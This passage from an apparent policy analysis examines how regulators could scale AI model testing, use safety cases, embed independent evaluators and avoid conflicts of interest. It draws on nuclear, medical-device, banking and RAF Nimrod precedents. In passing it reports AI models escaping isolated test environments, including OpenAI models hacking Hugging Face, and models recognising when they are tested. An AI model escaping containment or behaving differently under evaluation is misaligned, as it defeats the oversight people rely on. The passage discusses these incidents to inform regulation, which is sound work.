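Nuclear regulators match effort to danger, which they call a "graded approach". Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a small research reactor needs a less extensive safety analysis than a large one, but its operator can't use grading to skip a safety requirement. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they contain and how it could escape, and doesn't count safety equipment that would limit a release. The closest equivalent for AI is to test a model with its safeguards off. But inspectors can measure radioactive material before the safety analysis begins, whereas much of an AI model's hazard becomes visible only through testing.

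EU law on medical devices varies how much checking it requires by type of product. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that a simple device, such as an ordinary wheelchair, meets the rules, but an independent body has to assess a pacemaker. Implants normally need a clinical study, though a manufacturer can sometimes avoid one by showing that its product is equivalent to an implant already on the market. If a competitor makes the older implant, the manufacturer needs a contract that gives it full access to that implant's technical documents.

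The Code of Practice has a similar shortcut. A provider doesn't need independent external evaluations of a risk if its AI model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant light benchmarks, and the provider must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes it does if that model is its own.

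US experience with hip implants shows how comparisons with earlier products can fail. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants, which about 93,000 people worldwide had received. Regulators had allowed the version sold in the US without requiring a clinical trial, because it was similar to earlier devices. Small differences between successive products can add up, and the earlier product may never have been thoroughly tested.

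Both problems could arise under the Code. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Saturated benchmarks weaken the comparison further, since no later model can outscore a reference model that got 100%. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for this purpose, so the AI Office has grounds to reject a comparison based on a saturated one. It could also ask providers to compare every new model with the last one that outsiders tested in full.

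Financial regulators look mainly at who would suffer if a firm failed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, most financial firms must test their important computer systems every year. Firms that authorities select, based partly on their importance to the financial system, must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally at least once every three years. Size is a reasonable guide for banks, because the failure of a large bank usually harms more people, but it is a much poorer guide to the damage an AI company's model could do.

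### Small companies with dangerous models

Mougan and colleagues argue that a regulator should weigh a test's burden against the provider's size and capacity. A €500,000 study would take 25% of a company's budget if it spends €2 million a year, but 0.025% if it spends €2 billion. If only large companies can afford the required tests, the rules may protect them from competition.

The harm attackers can do with a downloaded model doesn't depend on how many people its maker employs. If a start-up and a large company released equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, a lighter test for the start-up would leave the public with less protection against the same danger.

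Company size can also be misleading. The EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises depends on staff, turnover and assets. A company with 200 employees and almost no sales can qualify even if it has raised a lot of money, subject to rules about who owns it. Mougan and colleagues partly deal with this by asking how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, a start-up that spends €50 million on training and keeps nothing for safety tests has caused its own shortage of testing funds. They also consider the release strategy, which matters because a provider can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

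The Code mostly reduces paperwork for small providers. They may submit less detailed reports and can ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, but the Code doesn't exempt them from evaluating their models. This is sensible because a shorter report can still contain the results that matter. If a small company can't afford a necessary test, sharing the cost or equipment is safer than accepting a weaker test. The Code already encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

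### Matching effort to a risk that is still unknown

Tiered testing is partly circular because the regulator should demand more testing where the risk is higher, but needs testing to find out how high the risk is. Mougan and colleagues propose estimating the risk first from indirect signs, such as the training data, and revising the estimate after each test.

It also helps to ask whether a test could change the decision. Suppose a dangerous model would cause €50 million in damage, restrictions costing €4 million would prevent all of it, and a perfect study would cost €0.5 million. Without the study, the regulator either restricts the model or leaves it unrestricted, depending on which has the lower expected cost. If the regulator commissions the study, it restricts the model only if the model is dangerous.

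| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a study | Expected cost without a study | Expected cost with a study, before its price | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Allow | €0.25 million | €0.02 million | €0.23 million |
| 5% | Allow | €2.5 million | €0.2 million | €2.3 million |
| 95% | Restrict | €4 million | €3.8 million | €0.2 million |

The study is worth its price only in the middle row. At 95% the risk is highest, but the regulator would restrict the model even without the study, which would probably only confirm that decision. **The amount of testing a regulator demands should therefore depend on how unsure it is about the decision, as well as on the size of the risk.** If a model has already solved Zero Energy, another test of whether it can break into networks adds little, and the provider should spend the money on testing its safeguards instead.

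In this example, the study is worth doing whenever the chance of danger is between about 1% and 87%. The regulator can begin with a rough guess of that chance, which is enough to tell whether it falls within such a wide range.

Catastrophic harms make this much harder. If the possible damage is €10 billion, the same study is worth its price even if the chance of that damage is only 1 in 20,000, and no indirect sign can rule out a chance that small. Precaution then favours almost unlimited testing. The Code's wording also favours more testing. Its recitals call for effort proportionate to the risk, but they often call for state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, which a cheap screening test can rarely do.

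The burden of testing still limits how much a regulator should demand. Long tests can delay a model that helps defenders repair software. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, and a regulator that keeps adding tests can delay a release by months. Tests can also endanger outsiders, as the incidents of 2026 showed. David Slater, whose company tests AI models' hacking skills, described in Axios models trying to escape from isolated test environments. Mougan and colleagues discuss the burden on providers and their users, but a regulator should also count the danger to people who have nothing to do with the test.

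Proportionality can also oblige a regulator to test more. If a €500,000 study could show that stricter refusals are enough, a regulator that withdrew the model without the study would struggle to prove that the withdrawal was necessary.

Mougan and colleagues leave the central measurements to future research. They don't say how much information makes a test suitable, when two tests count as equally effective, or how to make a test cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. They also accept that the final weighing requires a value judgement. They ask researchers who develop tests to publish each test's burden and effectiveness alongside those of competing tests. Until then, a regulator can collect some of this information by requiring providers to report, with every result, what the test cost, how many days of staff time it took and whether any AI model has already reached the top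 score.

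## Who should build the assessment, and who should check it?

The value of a test also depends on who runs it and who interprets the result. A provider knows its AI model best but benefits from a reassuring answer. A public body has less reason to play down the risk but knows less about the model. Regulators can use or combine three basic arrangements: the provider writes the assessment and the regulator reviews it, independent evaluators test the AI model, or a public body builds its own risk models.

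### The provider writes a safety case

A regulator can ask the provider to present its assessment as a safety case, with a claim, an argument, and the evidence for and against it. The table shows a safety case for the hospital example, using the same invented figures as before.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The public version of the AI model leads to fewer than six successful attacks on hospitals a year |
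| Argument | 200 attempts × 0.1 (get past the safeguards) × 0.9 (break in) × 0.3 (missed by hospitals) = 5.4 attacks |
| Evidence | Tests of the safeguards, tests of the model's hacking ability, and hospitals' security records |
| Counter-evidence | A newly published trick that gets past the safeguards three times in ten, which would raise the figure to 16.2 |

The case would look just as convincing without the last row, but the claim would be wrong. A regulator should therefore require a section on counter-evidence and check it against what outsiders have reported.

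British law first required safety cases in 1984, for industrial sites where a major accident could happen. The approach later spread to nuclear power, railways and aviation, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A company has to convince itself that its activities are safe before it tries to convince the regulator.

The best-known failure of this approach was the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case that declared the Nimrod fleet safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official review, published in 2009. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the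 accident. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and writing the case became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) described how this happened. The ministry outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The safety case never addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

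Military safety cases in general had similar faults. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether the authors had followed the procedure rather than whether the argument was right. An earlier rail crash inquiry had heard the same complaint about auditors who "chase paper trails".

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended making them short and easy to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for reasons a system might be dangerous. He also wanted the military or its regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

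This last recommendation needs some adjustment for AI. The manufacturers built the Nimrod and the air force operated it, whereas an AI provider usually both builds its model and runs it. Moving the whole safety case to the regulator would exclude the staff with the most practical knowledge. A regulator can instead require those staff to help write it, and interview a few of them without their managers present. If the engineers on duty have never heard of the safety case, the company probably isn't using it.

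### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI began adopting safety cases in autumn 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

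OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Nuclear and aircraft safety cases mostly concern systems in operation, but OpenAI's approach also covers training. This makes sense because an AI model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

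According to the same document, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A regulator could test this claim directly. An inspector could choose a job at random, have someone give the order without warning, and time how long the output takes to stop. The inspector should also measure how long staff take to decide whether to give the order, since a 35-second stop is of little use if the decision takes ten hours.

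Providers also write documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its internal safety framework to the EU's Code of Practice and California's law. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the internal framework. Translating internal rules into legal terms helps a regulator, but it could also produce a safety document that staff never consult. The AI Office should compare the public document with the records of a release decision.

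The Code also requires providers to divide up responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement and offers a checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. Providers have to allocate four responsibilities:

- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks.
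- **Risk ownership** means managing those risks day to day.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners and watching how well they do.
- **Risk assurance** means checking, on behalf of the company's supervisory body, whether the whole arrangement works.

The people with these responsibilities must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator can use the list to find out who was supposed to challenge a safety case. If the manager responsible for releasing a model on time also provides the assurance, nobody inside the company has a strong reason to look for counter-evidence.

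### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Outside organisations can supply some of that challenge. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let them test early versions of its models for abilities such as hacking and planning laboratory work. But such tests usually happen shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, many depend on the company's own procedures, and models may recognise that they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the finished product could not have prevented that. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but the incident supports its argument.

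The proposed solution is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

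In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to METR, much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

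METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how far they have to rely on METR's judgement. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report said so.

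OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The scope of each project matters as much as the publication rights. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for attempts by AI models to undermine the methods used to control them. They are allowed to explain the limits of their work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both projects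 could find serious problems, but a favourable report from Transluce would provide little evidence about, for example, the safeguards against hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

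Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but bank examiners work for a public supervisor. A bank can't edit their reports to that supervisor or end their access, whereas an AI company that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it. A report by embedded evaluators therefore gives a regulator good reason to ask for particular documents, but is a weak substitute for having them. To act on METR's findings, the AI Office would have to use its own powers to obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

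### What makes an evaluator independent

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The AI Office wants to go further and score evaluators on both. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled at testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts responded well but had questions and concerns, including about how to score financial and management independence.

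METR shows why a score based on money alone would miss an evaluator's dependence on access to models. METR is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a large amount of free access to their models, and it can't do embedded work without their consent. An evaluator might fear that publishing a harsh report would lose it access to the next model, even if it had never received money from the company. A scoring system could therefore cover who can end the evaluator's access, on what grounds and with how much notice.

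The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should be able to see, how to settle disputes about scope, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. It also asks whether a regulator should grade them. Clear answers on redaction would be especially useful, because METR's experience suggests that even a company that offers wide access may let little of the evidence become public.

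Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Much of what an embedded evaluator learns comes from conversations and internal records, so nobody else can reproduce it. A regulator could therefore ask for at least one important finding in a form that a second team can check.

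### The AI Office builds its own risk models

Evaluators invited by a company will mainly examine that company. The AI Office also needs to compare providers, and it has hired contractors to help. The contract is worth €9.08 million and has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover different systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI and society interact. The sixth covers software and infrastructure for testing AI agents.

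The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists what contractors for the first five lots have to deliver, although the details vary by lot:

- workshops with the AI Office that produce a risk model, risk scenarios and matching thresholds
- new tests that only the Commission can see
- a way to fit existing public tests into the same framework
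- a standard procedure and report template for risk assessments
- more complex studies on request, such as uplift studies
- regular briefings on new AI models, incidents and safeguards

The order of this work makes sense because the scenarios can show which tests the AI Office needs. Before relying on a score from a private test, the office should let independent experts check the test for faulty tasks, like those Ding and Wu found in CyberGym.

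The CBRN lot went to a group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI will also attack AI models in tests for the manipulation lot. SecureBio will supply biological tests and compare AI models' results with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026).

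The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) says that the project runs until the end of 2028 and includes a technical toolkit for checking compliance. METR has a contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control.

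The budget is small for so many tasks. If the AI Office divided it equally, each lot would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years. The €500,000 study in the earlier screening example would use one lot's entire budget for a year. Expensive uplift trials will have to be rare unless several authorities share the cost.

Staff are also scarce. The unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR has six people inside Anthropic, and placing a team of that size with each of ten providers would take 60. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* announces about 40 contract posts for enforcing the AI Act in 2027, if the budget allows. The posts include legal and administrative roles as well as technical ones, so not all of the new staff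 will test models. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to at most six years in total, and applicants must be EU citizens.

A body that employs people on short contracts loses knowledge whenever they leave. The AI Office should therefore make sure that its permanent staff can run and change the risk models without contractors. Otherwise, if a court asked in 2029 how a figure from 2027 was calculated, the Office might be unable to explain it.

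The AI Office can use its own powers to get information that contractors and embedded evaluators lack. Its first questions to providers were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, they showed that the Office expected companies to have their documents ready, after a period of very cooperative supervision. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A whistleblower could reveal that a safety case left out a failed test, which no benchmark would show.

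### Who checks the regulator's methods?

A public body that builds its own risk models can also become attached to them, so it needs someone to look for mistakes. The US nuclear regulator, for example, appointed the Lewis group to review the Reactor Safety Study.

The UK's AI Security Institute has commissioned an outside review of its risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), a contract notice from the government department responsible for the institute, records an award of £63,542.92 to SaferAI in October 2025. The department received one tender and held no competition, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons". The notice's one-line description of the work doesn't show what SaferAI had to examine. A body that commissions such a review should publish the questions, the findings and its response, with any dangerous details removed.

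The choice of reviewer also shows how few organisations do this work. SaferAI's researchers led development of the six-step method for estimating losses from AI-enabled attacks. SaferAI has since reviewed the UK institute's methods and joined the group that builds CBRN risk models for the AI Office. Its experience is a good reason to hire it, but if its method overlooks something, both public bodies could overlook it too.

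Suppose a provider's assessors and a regulator's assessors each overlook one dangerous attack route in five. If their misses are independent, both will overlook about 4% of the routes. If both use the same contractor's method and therefore miss the same routes, both will overlook 20%, and the second assessment adds nothing. Engineers look for this kind of problem in safety systems and call it common-cause failure.

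### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Several contractors have more than one role, and each combination creates a different problem.

| Organisation | Roles | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Builds biological tests for the AI Office and evaluates models for Anthropic | Knowledge of private tests could reach a company that has to pass them |
| METR | Advises the AI Office on loss of control and works inside Anthropic and OpenAI | It may need the goodwill of companies that its methods will judge |
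| Technopolis Group | Helped the AI Office prepare the Code and now builds a toolkit for compliance | It may be slow to see faults in rules that it helped to prepare |
| GovAI | Works on CBRN threats for the AI Office and has published a proposal for embedded evaluation | The AI Office may give a familiar adviser's proposal too much weight |

This does not mean that any of them has behaved improperly, and excluding them all would deprive the AI Office of much of the available expertise. SecureBio, for example, already has a contract to build similar tests for the US government, and people who have worked inside AI companies know where those companies' assessments tend to be weak. The AI Office's procedural rules for formal evaluations require it to consider experts' recent contracts with providers but let it judge each case individually.

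An organisation can manage some conflicts by keeping the people who write private tests separate from those who work with a company, and the AI Office can inspect that separation. Shared assumptions are harder to deal with because they can cause errors even when everyone is honest. The best protection is to have a group that uses a different method review the work, and to pay it for finding faults. For instance, the AI Office could ask engineers who use STPA to review a risk model built from expert estimates.

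Changing how evaluators are chosen and paid can also help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a system in which a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI risk is much harder to measure than pollution, so repeating the tests would catch fewer errors. But a regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all providers contribute to, so that no provider could choose the most lenient evaluator.

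California legislators are considering two related bills that OpenAI supports. SB 813 would build an infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors. Because such auditors would examine OpenAI, lawmakers should check who would choose and pay them, though the company's support isn't a reason to reject the bills.

### How much to publish

Outsiders can correct an assessment only if they can read it. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study could challenge its uncertainty estimates because the US nuclear regulator had published them. But a full risk scenario can also serve as an attack plan, so a regulator can use tiered disclosure, giving different readers different amounts of detail.

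| Reader | What they get for the hospital example |
|---|---|
| The public | The claim, the conclusion, the main assumptions, and a note on what the regulator removed and whether the conclusion depends on it |
| Vetted outside reviewers | The estimate for each step, its source and range, and the evidence against it |
| The regulator and experts it appoints | The complete attack path, the private tests and the unredacted records |

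The assumptions in the first row could take the form of the register that participants in the 2026 workshop on risk modelling proposed. Most of them are safe to publish. For example, publishing that the regulator expects half of all attackers to switch to open models would not reveal how to break into a hospital. For a virus, even the middle row may need cuts. It could give a probability for "laboratory work" but leave out the individual procedures.

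A regulator should distinguish between details kept secret because they would help attackers and details kept secret because they would help competitors. Anthropic gave the second reason for its redactions in METR's report. Concern about competitors can justify keeping information from the public, but not from a regulator, which doesn't sell AI models and has to protect trade secrets. A provider that wants to withhold something from the public should have to say which reason applies and give the regulator the full version.

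Restrictions should also end when the reason for them no longer applies. Once hospitals have repaired a software flaw, the regulator can publish the scenario that used it, and outside researchers can check the original estimate. But instructions for making a virus remain dangerous, so they may have to stay secret indefinitely.
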